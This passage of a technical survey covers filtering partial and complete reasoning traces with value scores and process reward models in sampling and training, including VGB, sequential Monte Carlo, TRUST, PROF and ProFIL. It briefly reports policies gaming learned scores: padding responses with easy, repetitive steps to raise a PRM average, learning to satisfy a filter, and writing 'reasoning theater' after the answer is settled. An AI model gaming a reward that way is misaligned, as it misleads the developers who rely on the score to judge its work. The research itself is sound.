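The value of a prefix equals the average value of its continuations, so with exact values the weights for adding a step sum to the weight for erasing one, and the walk adds and erases steps equally often. If the next steps all score worse than the prefix did, erasing becomes more likely, which lets the walk use a score that arrives late. For example, when the walk moves from a prefix with a score of 0.6 whose continuations average 0.2, it erases the last step 75% of the time.

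The 10% error also cancels out, because it makes the walk more likely to add an a and, by the same factor, more likely to erase it afterwards. In the long run, how often the walk visits a complete sequence depends only on the policy's probability for that sequence and the sequence's final score. Errors in the intermediate scores affect how long the walk takes to reach these long-run frequencies. Rohatgi and colleagues adapted the idea from a 1989 algorithm by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum, which turns approximate counts of a problem's solutions into random samples of them. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends VGB to continuous data and also finds that larger score errors slow the process but leave its target unchanged.

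The main guarantee requires the final score to be exact and every earlier score to be within a constant factor of the true value. For sequences of H steps, the walk then takes on the order of H² moves to get as close as desired to the correct distribution. A run may end on an unfinished sequence, so the developer has to repeat it up to about H times, which brings the total to H³. A modified walk reduces the total to H². This table compares the methods on the three-letter problem. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the amount of computation grows.

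| Length | Letters drawn, rejecting whole sequences | Letters drawn, exact score at each step | H³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 66,500 | 30 | 8,000 |
| 50 | 32 billion | 75 | 125,000 |
| 100 | 4 × 10^19 | 150 | 1 million |

H is the number of steps, and a step can be a whole block of text. A 32,000-token trace has about eight blocks of 4,096 tokens, so H² is about 64. If each token were a step, H² would be about a billion.

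The constant-factor condition is hard to meet. A single score of zero for a prefix that could still succeed violates it. A score of 0.01 where the true value is 0.001 may also violate it, even though the absolute error is only 0.009. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a small absolute error isn't enough for any efficient algorithm, yet the usual training losses do little to control relative errors at very low values.

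Another, weaker theorem covers scores whose relative error is small only on average, and it doesn't require an exact final score. VGB needs on the order of H⁵ moves in this case, and the theorem guarantees only coverage, meaning that VGB gives most good answers at least about 1/H of the probability they should have. A developer with an exact final check can draw a number of samples proportional to H and keep the best.

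The experiments use short texts, and none involves long mathematical reasoning. In one, a small model completed 32-symbol strings of balanced brackets from an opening unlike those in its training data. With the same number of calls to the policy, no setting of block-by-block best-of-N or rejection beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB came closer than step-level rejection to the correct distribution of test lengths (an error of 69.8 against 92.2), but the types of objects in the tests and the share of distinct tests were about the same for both methods. GPT-4o-mini also rated VGB's 32-token sentences without the letter "e" as more coherent. Rohatgi and colleagues say these benefits mostly come with extra computation.

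### Random cuts and hard cuts

VGB makes its moves one after another, which is slow on hardware built for parallel work. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a parallel method, sequential Monte Carlo, can match VGB's guarantees. It extends N prefixes by one step each and weights each prefix by its new score divided by its old one. It then redraws N prefixes at random in proportion to those weights, so promising prefixes get copied and weak ones usually disappear. This takes on the order of H rounds, compared with at least H² for VGB. But the guarantee requires N to grow with H², and even with an exact score, N must be at least about √H.

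On MATH-500, with a small Qwen policy and a 7-billion-parameter PRM, this method with 32 prefixes was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. The theory did not predict how accurate it would be. When Golowich and colleagues sharpened the PRM's scores on ten problems, accuracy often rose even though the scores moved further from those the theory calls for. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong prefixes more effectively but also lose some kinds of correct solution. Losing those solutions would distort a sample but do little harm when one right answer is enough. Guarantees about sampling therefore don't reliably predict which method will solve more problems.

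Keeping only the highest-valued prefixes can also lower the reward, even when the values are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example that works out as follows for sequences of 20 binary letters. A sequence that starts with 1 earns a reward of 0.002. One that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten letters are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The policy writes ten 0s by chance about once in 1,000 tries, so the value is 0.001 after an opening 0 and 0.002 after an opening 1. A search that keeps only the highest-valued prefix picks 1 and earns 0.002. A sampler that chooses letters in proportion to their values picks 0 a third of the time and then always ends with ten 0s, so its average reward is about 0.33. The search would have to keep hundreds of prefixes to avoid losing the better opening.

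A value score estimates how well the policy would do without help, so it can badly underrate a prefix that a guided search would finish easily.

### How often poor prefixes recover

A prefix with an exact value of 0.1 recovers 10% of the time, by definition. A developer needs to know how far values move during a trace, because large movements make an early cut more likely to discard a trace that would have ended well.

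Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this on AIME 2024 in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. They call the value of a prefix its "potential" and estimate it at 20 points along each trace, letting the policy finish each prefix 128 times. The table covers only traces that reached the right answer, on problems the model doesn't always solve.

| Policy | Value drops by 30 points or more | Value jumps by 40 points or more | Value below 5% just before the end | Value never falls more than 10 points in a step |
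| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 62% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 46% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 37% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41% | 55% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 36% | 0% | 36% |

Between 5% and 41% of correct traces lost at least 30 points of value at some stage. These drops were not consistently more common in the two Qwen3 models, which write long reasoning, than in the two Llama models, which don't. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, large drops were rarer, occurring in 5% to 17% of correct traces in the three models tested.

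The last column probably overstates how erratic the traces are. With 128 continuations, the standard error of the difference between two estimates can reach 6 points, so chance will produce some falls of 10 points over 19 steps, though it can't easily explain jumps of 40 points.

Those jumps matter most for early filtering. Typically, the model finds a symmetry or a root, and its chance of solving the problem goes from low to high. Before such a step, every trace has a low value, including those about to take it, and if the step depends on chance, no score could identify those traces in advance. Some jumps came from steps that look trivial to a person, such as substituting a number into an equation. Other traces keep a value below 5% until just before the end. Bachmann and colleagues link almost all of these to lucky guesses, so a filter that selects training data might do well to reject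 them.

Finding out how a typical bad start turns out requires looking at wrong traces as well as correct ones. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) took wrong traces for 131 MATH-500 questions, cut them at various points and had the model continue each prefix 32 times. They did the same with correct traces. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved these questions 50.3% of the time from scratch, 38.3% of the time from the first 30% of a wrong trace, and 70.3% of the time from the first 30% of a correct one. Even a filter that perfectly identified which traces would fail would, at that depth, have stopped prefixes that the model could often complete correctly on another try.

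*Re²* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar experiment. It reports that the first 20% of most wrong answers already lowers accuracy significantly, and that models rarely recover from a misguided start. The two results may differ less than their wording suggests, because the fall from 50.3% to 38.3% is a relative loss of 24%, which is significant but means models still often recover.

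Continuing a failed trace is less likely to succeed from a later point. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) shows that in failed AIME 2026 traces from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, success rates are high for early prefixes, then fall sharply and stay low. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), keeping the first 75% of each trace and regenerating the rest typically did not repair flawed reasoning. But going back to just before the error can help. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) finds failed traces in which other continuations from the last valid passage reach the right answer, and for these, going back to that passage wastes less than starting again.

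Training can change how well a policy recovers from errors. Kim and colleagues trained their model to continue from prefixes of its own rare failures. Afterwards, it lost 3.3 or 6.5 points when continuing from the first 30% of a wrong trace, depending on how they chose the prefixes, down from 12.0. A model trained on ordinary problems of medium difficulty had similar overall accuracy but lost 16.9 points. The models that recovered better also gained less from correct prefixes (about 12 points instead of 20). A threshold that suits one version of a policy may therefore reject too much from the next.

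### TRUST: steering compared with best-of-4

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee et al., 2026) is one of the few papers to compare filtering partial traces with choosing among complete traces while giving both methods the same value model and about the same amount of time. Its method, TRUST, works with models that look at camera images, write a short piece of reasoning and then drive a car or move a robot arm. The value model reads the images and the reasoning so far and estimates the probability that the finished reasoning will be correct. To train it, Karnik and colleagues used a language-model judge to label each trace, then copied the label to every position in that trace.

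TRUST doesn't discard a trace whose value falls below the threshold. It changes the probabilities of the policy's ten most likely next tokens:

new probability ∝ π(token | prefix) × exp(β(g(token) − average g)).

Here g is the log-odds of success if the policy writes that token, and β sets the steering strength. At β = 15, the setting for driving, log-odds 0.1 above average multiply a token's weight by 4.5.

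The judge assessed 730 traces from driving scenes that the value model had not seen in training.

| Measure | Untouched | Best-of-4 | TRUST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct traces | 75.9% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| Wrong traces put right | – | 46.0% | 76.1% |
| Correct traces spoiled | – | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Time per decision | – | 2.22 s | 2.27 s |

Best-of-4 can only return a trace that the policy wrote, so it fails when all four are wrong. Steering can produce a trace the policy would rarely write, but it also interferes with traces that would have been fine. Per 1,000 traces, TRUST repairs 183 and spoils 43, while best-of-4 repairs 111 and spoils 11. Steering is therefore the better choice unless spoiling a correct trace is more than about 2.3 times as bad as leaving a wrong one unrepaired. Steering took about 81% longer than the untouched policy.

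The same kind of judge supplied the training labels and the test results, so the results may overstate how well both methods work. When another judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked 100 scenes, the improvement was slightly smaller, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

In simulated driving, steering reduced collisions only from 16.2% to 15.3% across all 888 clips. The drop was larger on 300 difficult clips, from 15.3% to 10.7%, while best-of-4 left collisions on those clips unchanged. But Karnik and colleagues defined the difficult clips as the ones where the untouched policy had strayed furthest from the recorded route, and a policy that has just done badly tends to do better on a second run. The percentages imply that collisions on the other 588 clips rose from 98 to 104.

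For the robot arm, steering raised the accuracy of statements about whether the arm was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of statements about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the share of tasks completed went from 78.9% to 78.3%, as steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. When Karnik and colleagues replaced the reasoning with gibberish in 100 episodes, the arm succeeded in 90, compared with 86 with its own reasoning and 89 with correct reasoning. Filtering the reasoning can't help much if the arm's actions barely depend on its content.

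### A decision procedure

Filtering complete answers is the sensible default because most reward models were trained to judge complete answers, and because it depends less on how it is set up. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared the two approaches on open-ended questions with a language-model judge. Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N complete answers, improved steadily as N grew. A search over partial answers did worse than a single unfiltered answer for one 8-billion-parameter model on science questions.

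Trace length is the main reason to depart from the default. Stopping a trace early saves little when traces are a few hundred tokens long, but it can save a large part of the budget when they run to tens of thousands. Length can also make complete filtering impractical, as in the three-letter problem, because the policy almost never gets through every step without a fatal mistake. A system then needs to keep good prefixes and redo bad steps, and its final check has to be reliable enough to catch the errors that partial filtering misses.

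The next step is to measure how good the score is at each depth. The most useful figure is how often the policy succeeds when it finishes the lowest-scoring quarter of held-out prefixes, because this also measures recovery.

Whether that success rate is low enough depends on what will replace a dropped trace. Suppose new traces on the same problem take L tokens and succeed with probability p. A new trace yields p/L correct answers per token, and finishing a t-token prefix with value v yields v/(L − t). Dropping the prefix and starting a new trace is therefore better when

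v < p × (L − t) / L.

With p = 0.4 and L = 8,000, the threshold is 0.30 after 2,000 tokens and 0.10 after 6,000. It falls because less text remains to be written, so giving up late needs a stronger reason than giving up early. On a hard problem with p = 0.05, the threshold after 2,000 tokens is below 0.04. (If nothing will replace the trace, the rule for abstaining applies instead.)

The choice also depends on the type of computing budget. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, recommends best-of-N for simple tasks with many samples, search over prefixes for hard questions with few samples, and early rejection when there are more than 1,000 samples or speed is critical. The 1,000-sample threshold is too strict, because the pruning systems described earlier save time even with 64 traces if GPU memory is tight. Methods that go back and redo steps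 are better suited to a limit on total computation than to a limit on waiting time.

A false rejection does little harm with 64 traces but a lot with a single attempt, so the filter should reject more cautiously when there are fewer traces. According to *Verify to Amplify* (2026), rejecting a correct prefix may lead to an unnecessary "I don't know", and accepting a faulty one may lead to a wrong answer. A later check can still catch a faulty prefix but can't recover a correct one that was rejected.

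That difference supports a mixed design, with lenient cuts early and a strict check at the end. In an invented example, a system generates 1,000 traces of 8,000 tokens each, of which 400 would be correct if finished. It can drop some traces after 2,000 tokens, and a final check then keeps 90% of the correct traces that remain and 20% of the wrong ones. If the early score is accurate, 4% of the traces in the lowest-scoring quarter and 16% of those in the next quarter would have been correct. If the score is less accurate, those figures are 12% and 36%.

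| Early cut | Tokens written | Correct traces accepted, accurate score | Tokens for each | Correct traces accepted, weaker score | Tokens for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.0 million | 360 | 22,200 | 360 | 22,200 |
| Lowest quarter | 6.5 million | 351 | 18,500 | 333 | 19,500 |
| Lowest half | 5.0 million | 315 | 15,900 | 252 | 19,800 |

Dropping the lowest quarter of prefixes is worthwhile with either score, but dropping the lowest half is worthwhile only if the score is accurate. With the weaker score, dropping half instead of a quarter loses another 81 correct traces and slightly increases the compute used per accepted trace. A developer who isn't sure how accurate their score is can start by dropping the lowest quarter and let 100 prefixes from the second-lowest quarter run to the end. The share of these that turn out correct will have a standard error below five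 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 16% (the accurate score) from 36% (the weaker one).

The calculation assumes that the final check's errors are independent of the early score. If one model supplies both scores, a plausible but wrong approach that scores high early will often score high at the end too. The final check should therefore use different evidence where possible, such as running the code or comparing final answers. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) keeps several traces going and takes a vote among their final answers. Within each trace, it randomly accepts or redraws each step, with a probability based on a value score combined with a step-correctness score.

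## Filtering traces for training

The scores used to select which answer to return can also be used to select which traces a model is trained on. Scoring errors then train the model to imitate flawed traces and leave good ones out of the training data.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The basic method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *LightReasoner* credits to a 2023 paper by Yuan and colleagues. As *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines it, a model writes K traces for each problem x, and an answer checker keeps those with the correct final answer. The developer then trains a student model on the kept traces. The student can be a new model or the one that wrote them. For each kept trace with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimizes

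loss = −Σ_t ln p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}).

This raises the probability of every token in the trace, including the tokens of any wrong step.

Large pipelines add learned filters to the checker. Tencent sampled four traces per question for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), its model for robots that reason about images. A trace had to score above a threshold for its type of task, and a language-model critic rejected reasoning that was incoherent, repetitive or not based on the image. The pipeline also favoured questions on which the traces agreed. It kept about a million traces, but the paper doesn't report what each filter contributed.

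### Right answers from bad reasoning

In a problem from MetaMathQA, a public training set, Jerry takes two 2-gram antacids that are 5% zinc and x 1-gram antacids that are 15% zinc, for a total of 650 milligrams of zinc. One trace in the set counts only one of the 2-gram antacids and gets x = 3.67. It then rounds down to 3, the right answer, on the grounds that nobody takes a fraction of an antacid.

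Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *EntroCoT* to argue for filtering on more than the answer. Another of their examples shows how hard it is to judge reasoning. A table marks the days when three people can't attend a meeting, and the question asks which day suits the most people. *EntroCoT* faults the trace for counting absences, but this method is valid because the day with the fewest absences suits the most people. The trace's mistake is that it miscounts the absences.

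Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, model the problem with two numbers. Let α be the chance that a trace's reasoning is valid, and ε the chance that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the share of traces that pass the checker is

α + ε(1 − α).

The second term represents luck, which matters most on hard problems. With ε = 0.05, about 3% of passing traces have invalid reasoning when α = 0.6, but about 49% do when α = 0.05. Filtering with an answer checker therefore produces the worst training data on the problems where good traces are rarest.

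In 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Claude classified 26.28% of the responses with correct answers as having flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues ranked the correct responses by average PRM score and dropped the lower half, which removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 correct responses, the filter would drop 173 flawed and 327 sound ones, and keep 90 flawed and 410 sound ones. This lowers the flawed share from 26% to 18% but discards 44% of the sound responses. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed responses, so the PRM helped only modestly.

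### PROF

Ye and colleagues built this ranking into reinforcement learning as PROF, short for Process Consistency Filter. For each problem, the policy writes n traces and the update uses m of them. In the main experiments n was 8 and m was 4. The filter works as follows:

1. An answer checker gives each trace a reward of 1 or −1.
2. A PRM scores every step, and PROF averages the scores. Traces with only one step, or with 30 or more, lose 10 points, which puts them last among the correct traces.
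3. PROF splits the traces into a correct and an incorrect group and decides how many to keep from each, as close to half and half as the groups allow.
4. From the correct group it keeps the traces with the highest averages. From the incorrect group, one version (PROF-POS) keeps traces at random, and the other (PROF-BOTH) keeps those with the lowest averages.

Suppose five correct traces have average step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and three wrong ones have averages of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. PROF-BOTH keeps the correct traces at 0.9 and 0.8 and the wrong ones at 0.3 and 0.2. It leaves out the wrong trace at 0.6 because that trace probably contains many sound steps, and training on it would discourage those steps along with the mistake.

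The groups need separate rankings because wrong traces often contain several good steps. When Ye and colleagues ranked all the traces together, the filter removed too many wrong ones and did worst of the versions they compared. Averaging the step scores (51.7%) also worked better than taking their minimum (50.9%) or their sum (50.6%).

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests. "PRM in the reward" means adding the average PRM score, multiplied by 0.8, to the checker's reward.

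| Policy | Untrained | GRPO | PRM in the reward | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.6% | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The gains over GRPO are small for the 7-billion-parameter model. PROF-POS scored slightly lower than GRPO on four of the five tests, and its average is higher only because of AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. On Llama, PROF-BOTH did worse than GRPO. The PRM was trained on Qwen's style of solution, so its scores for Llama's wrong traces may have been inaccurate.

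PROF also samples twice as many traces as GRPO in this table. The extra samples don't explain the whole gain, because a version that filtered both groups at random did only slightly better than GRPO. Ye and colleagues also compared the methods at equal estimated compute, and PROF scored almost two points higher. The filter also improved a form of rejection sampling that trains only on correct traces. Sampling eight traces per problem and training on the correct ones gave 37.75%, and using PROF to select from the eight gave 39.29%.

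PROF's effect on the reasoning itself was modest. Among correct answers to test problems, Claude found flawed reasoning in 8% after GRPO and 6% after PROF. The untrained model's rate was 26%, measured on different problems, so ordinary training on answers probably produced most of the reduction.

### Why filtering was steadier than an added reward

All three policies did worse with the PRM score added to the reward than without it. The policy's word choices became almost deterministic while its responses grew longer and more repetitive, apparently because extra easy steps raise the average score.

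GRPO's reward scaling may be part of the reason. For example, four wrong traces for a hard problem might have average PRM scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56. With the checker's reward alone, all four get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. When the PRM score is added, GRPO scales the rewards within the group, which gives the traces advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The largest of these exceed in size the advantages of −1 and 1 that wrong and right traces get in an evenly split group, although the PRM scores hardly differ and every trace failed.

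PROF never creates such an update. The PRM only decides which traces take part, and the checker alone decides whether the policy should write more or fewer like them. A poor PRM can waste good traces, but it can't turn a wrong answer into a success. With a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, PROF still reached 50.5–51.0% on the 7-billion-parameter policy. (A policy can still learn to satisfy a filter, since passing it is the way to be reinforced.)

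Added rewards can work when they measure other properties of the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of task with rewards for answers only. They measured the reasoning's influence on the answer by cutting the reasoning short at each token and recording how much the probability of the final answer changed. This influence fell on 19 of the tasks. On 17, it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Adding direct rewards for both properties improved them, and accuracy matched that of ordinary training. One possible reason is that the influence measure comes from the policy's current behaviour, so it doesn't go out of date as a fixed PRM does.

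### ProFIL

A trace can also contain correct steps that serve no purpose. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) use the term "reasoning theater" for what a model writes after its answer is settled. Their method, ProFIL (Probe-Filtered Reinforcement Learning), withholds reward from such traces.

To label the training data, the method interrupts a trace after each step and makes the model answer immediately. The first step at which this forced answer is correct is the commitment point, and every later step counts as theater. If a model first answers 1,200 and then corrects itself to 200, the commitment point is the correction, so the method doesn't penalize it. A trace that never yields a correct answer has no theater by this definition.

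A probe learns to predict these labels from the activations of the original model, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99 on held-out data. Parekh and Goyal then freeze both the probe and a copy of the original model. During training, the policy writes a trace, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe gives each step a probability of being theater. If p̄ is the average over the steps, r the checker's reward (1 or 0) and τ the threshold, the filter computes

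r̃ = r if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise

A = (r̃ − group mean of r̃) / group standard deviation of r̃ if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise.

A lower τ is stricter. It was 0.2 for LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.5 elsewhere.

Setting a flagged trace's advantage to zero, as well as its reward, matters because otherwise the policy would learn to avoid a correct trace as if it were wrong. Suppose four of eight traces are correct and the probe flags one of those four. The other three correct traces get an advantage of 1.29, and the wrong ones get −0.77. The flagged trace gets 0, so the policy does not learn from it. If the filter had removed only its reward, it would also have got −0.77. A drawback is that a wrong trace is not penalized if the probe flags it.

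The table shows the share of theater that the frozen probe detected after training, using a cutoff of 0.9. It also shows accuracy, measured from one answer per problem at temperature zero.

| Task | Theater, GRPO | Theater, ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL | Change in length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% | −19% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% | −4% |
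| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% | −18% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% | +5% |

Parekh and Goyal report that theater fell by 11–100%. The 100% is for GSM8K, where it fell from three traces in 500 to none. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by five points, but there was so little theater to remove that the rise probably has another cause. It could be variation between runs, since each condition had only one training run.

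LiveCodeBench is the most informative benchmark because theater was common there and fell by 72%. Whether accuracy rose or fell depends on the measure. Peak accuracy during training, with randomly sampled answers, was 30% for GRPO and 37% for ProFIL. At the end of training, GRPO solved 28 of the 131 test problems and ProFIL solved 24. The final results better reflect the finished model, since a peak over many checkpoints is partly luck.

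The definition of theater may have contributed to this loss. Only traces from which the model can give a correct answer count as having theater, so the filter mainly removes successful traces. Among GRPO's traces for LiveCodeBench, the third with the most theater were correct about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for the third with the least. When correct programs are scarce, losing some as training examples could easily slow learning.

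Parekh and Goyal used the probe both to train the policy and to measure the result, so they also evaluated traces with judges that had no access to its scores. On 100 LiveCodeBench traces from each model, GPT-4.1 rated the reasoning faithful in 49% for GRPO and 73% for ProFIL. Another judge compared pairs of traces and picked the one with more padding for its length, so 50% would mean no difference. It picked the GRPO trace in 71% of pairs on GSM8K, 72% on tool use, 58% on MMLU-Redux and 57% on LiveCodeBench. The judges' results match the probe's in direction but not in size, since the pairwise difference was smallest on LiveCodeBench, where the probe measured the largest drop.

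A length penalty produced the shortest traces on LiveCodeBench, but theater rose to 37.4%, and accuracy was 22.9%. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) uses a more targeted penalty. It first trains on the shortest correct trace for each problem, then penalizes only the tokens after the first correct answer, which it finds by matching text rather than with a probe.

### Tasks without an answer checker

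When no program can check the answer, the learned score has to serve as a check on the answer as well as the reasoning. The share of correct traces in the training set then depends on the policy's accuracy. If the policy is right 5% of the time, a filter that keeps 90% of correct traces and 20% of wrong ones would produce a training set in which 81% of the traces are wrong.

Developers tend to limit how much they rely on learned scores. During training, Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0's answers were scored by fixed rules wherever a program could parse them, and by a language-model judge only for open-ended questions. If the judge failed to return a verdict, the developers left the trace out of the update instead of counting it as wrong.

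Another precaution is to show the scorer the reasoning without the final answer, so it can't give a high score just because the answer looks right. The reward model in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) works this way. Its training data pairs sound reasoning with at least four versions into which a language model has introduced errors. This trains the scorer to detect those errors, but a policy's own mistakes may look different.

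A learned score can also measure whether the reasoning helps to predict a known outcome. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027), in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, train a model to reason about a customer's past purchases and recommend the next product. They know what the customer bought, but no checker can tell whether an argument about someone's taste is sound. Their score for a trace is

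Δ = ln p(product | history, trace) − ln p(product | history),

which is positive if reading the trace makes the real purchase more likely. They sampled five traces per customer history and compared three ways of picking one for training. The results are for video games, on a scale that gives more credit the higher the right product ranks.

| Trace used for training | Ranking score |
| --- | --- |
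| Random choice | 0.0587 |
| First trace with Δ above zero | 0.0594 |
| Trace with the highest Δ | 0.0746 |

The threshold had almost no effect because 94.0% of the traces passed it. Ranking the traces for each history by the same scores worked much better. A developer can catch this kind of failure before training by counting how many traces a filter rejects.

Purchases still provide a known outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues say their method would need an external value function for creative writing or legal argument, which they leave to future work.

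### Discarding, trimming or repairing a trace

A trace with one bad step may contain a lot of good reasoning. EntroCoT, the method of Li, Wang and colleagues, looks for the place where a trace goes wrong but then discards the whole trace.

It starts from traces written by a strong model and cuts each into five segments at tokens where DeepSeek-R1 is most uncertain about what comes next, spread out so that the cuts don't cluster. It leaves out the last segment, which may reveal the answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model then continues from each of the four remaining prefixes eight times. If a₁ to a₄ are the shares of continuations that reach the right answer, EntroCoT keeps the trace only if

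a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ a₃ ≤ a₄.

The method estimates these values from roll-outs, so it doesn't train a scorer. A learned value model could replace these estimates and avoid most of the computation, which used 96 GPUs for the continuations and 64 for measuring uncertainty.

The filter discarded 13% of MetaMathQA and 44% of NuminaMath, another public training set. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

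| Training set and student | All traces | Filtered, random cuts | EntroCoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaMathQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 24.6% | 28.3% |
| MetaMathQA, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.2% | 25.3% | 27.6% |
| NuminaMath, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 33.1% | 35.2% |
| NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.9% | 40.7% | 46.1% |

Student models did better with fewer traces, but only when the traces were cut at uncertain tokens. When the traces were cut at random, the same test had little or no benefit.

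With eight continuations per prefix, the test is also very noisy. If the true success rate is 50% after all four prefixes, the estimates come out in the required order only 11% of the time. If the true rate climbs from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90%, the trace passes 66% of the time, so the filter rejects a third of such traces even though they improve as intended. If the true rate is 99% throughout, the trace passes 79% of the time. EntroCoT therefore favours problems that the small model almost always solves. It also sets aside problems on which every continuation fails.

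Traces that contain a mistake and its repair usually fail the test too, because the success rate drops after the mistake. Li, Wang and colleagues exclude these traces deliberately because they consider them harmful. However, a student model trained without any repairs has no examples of how to correct a mistake.

They propose repairing rejected traces by having a stronger model rewrite each one from the first segment that lowers the success rate. The new version would have to reach the right answer and pass the same test. They also suggest pairing the original and repaired traces for direct preference optimization, a training method that makes preferred text more likely relative to rejected text. They report no results for either idea.

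*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) keeps the correct opening steps of a failed trace. During reinforcement learning, a PRM finds the first wrong step, and the steps before it receive part of the reward that a correct trace would get. Ordinary GRPO would discourage these earlier steps along with the mistake, even though the trace may have been one step away from a solution that the policy happened not to sample. For stronger models, the method also ensures that these earlier steps never get a negative advantage.

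*The Weakest Link Tells It All* defines a prefix that contains an error as erroneous however it continues, and cutting a trace at its first error is consistent with that definition. But if the policy often repairs its mistakes, the cut discards the repairs. The cut also depends on the PRM locating the error correctly. If the PRM flags a sound step, the update treats the rest of the trace as a mistake.

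In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a false rejection only removes one example, but it teaches the policy to avoid correct reasoning when rejected traces are used as negative examples. PROF and ProFIL prevent this by leaving the correct traces they reject out of the update.

### Hard problems and rare solutions

Any filter that selects for correctness shifts the training set towards easy problems. For example, if a policy writes four traces per problem, an answer checker will generally keep more of the four for an easy problem than for a hard one.

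| Chance that a trace is correct | Problems left with no trace | Traces kept per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.01% | 3.6 |
| 40% | 13% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 81% | 0.2 |

If half the problems are of the first kind and half are of the last, the easy ones supply 95% of the training data. Keeping at most one trace per problem reduces the imbalance but doesn't restore problems with no surviving traces. In *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), a teacher model wrote one trace for each of 1,800 problems, and the filter kept 868 of those traces.

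More sampling helps only with problems that the teacher can sometimes solve. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) trained a student on 768 correct traces, one for every problem its teacher could solve unaided. This barely raised the student's average score, and the student often failed to stop writing. The paper's alternative is to insert hints into the teacher's reasoning.

Another option is to keep the hard problems and shorten the traces for easy ones. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model growing portions of each reasoning trace. They trimmed the trace where the model first reached the right answer, and kept the whole trace if the model still failed with substantial help, which happened for about 38% of the 1,000 problems. Training on these traces shortened the trained models' responses by 31.5% on average. Average accuracy on five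 mathematics tests changed by less than one point for three DeepSeek models and fell by 2.9 points for a Qwen model.

Losing variety among problems can be harmless. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared training on correct traces from 500 problems, sampled 128 times each, with training on correct traces from 16,000 problems, sampled four times each. Average accuracy was almost the same. However, they chose the 500 problems at random, whereas a filter keeps the easiest. In another experiment, closer to that case, student models trained only on problems they could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts still improved on new ones.

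Filtering with a learned score can also make solutions more alike, and the effect compounds if the student writes the next round of traces. Suppose 10% of a policy's correct solutions use geometry and the rest use algebra, and geometric solutions pass the filter half as often as algebraic ones because the score's training data contained few of them. If the student reproduces the mix it was trained on, geometry falls to 5.3% after one round, 2.7% after two and 1.4% after three. Every trace kept is correct, so checking answers wouldn't reveal the change.

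### When stricter filtering does not help

In PROF's experiments, the filter always kept four traces per problem. As the policy generated more traces to choose from, going from 4 to 16, accuracy rose and then fell. With PROF-POS, which uses the PRM only for correct traces, accuracy declined later, after 12. Choosing the top few from a larger group relies more on the PRM's scores, including the wrong ones.

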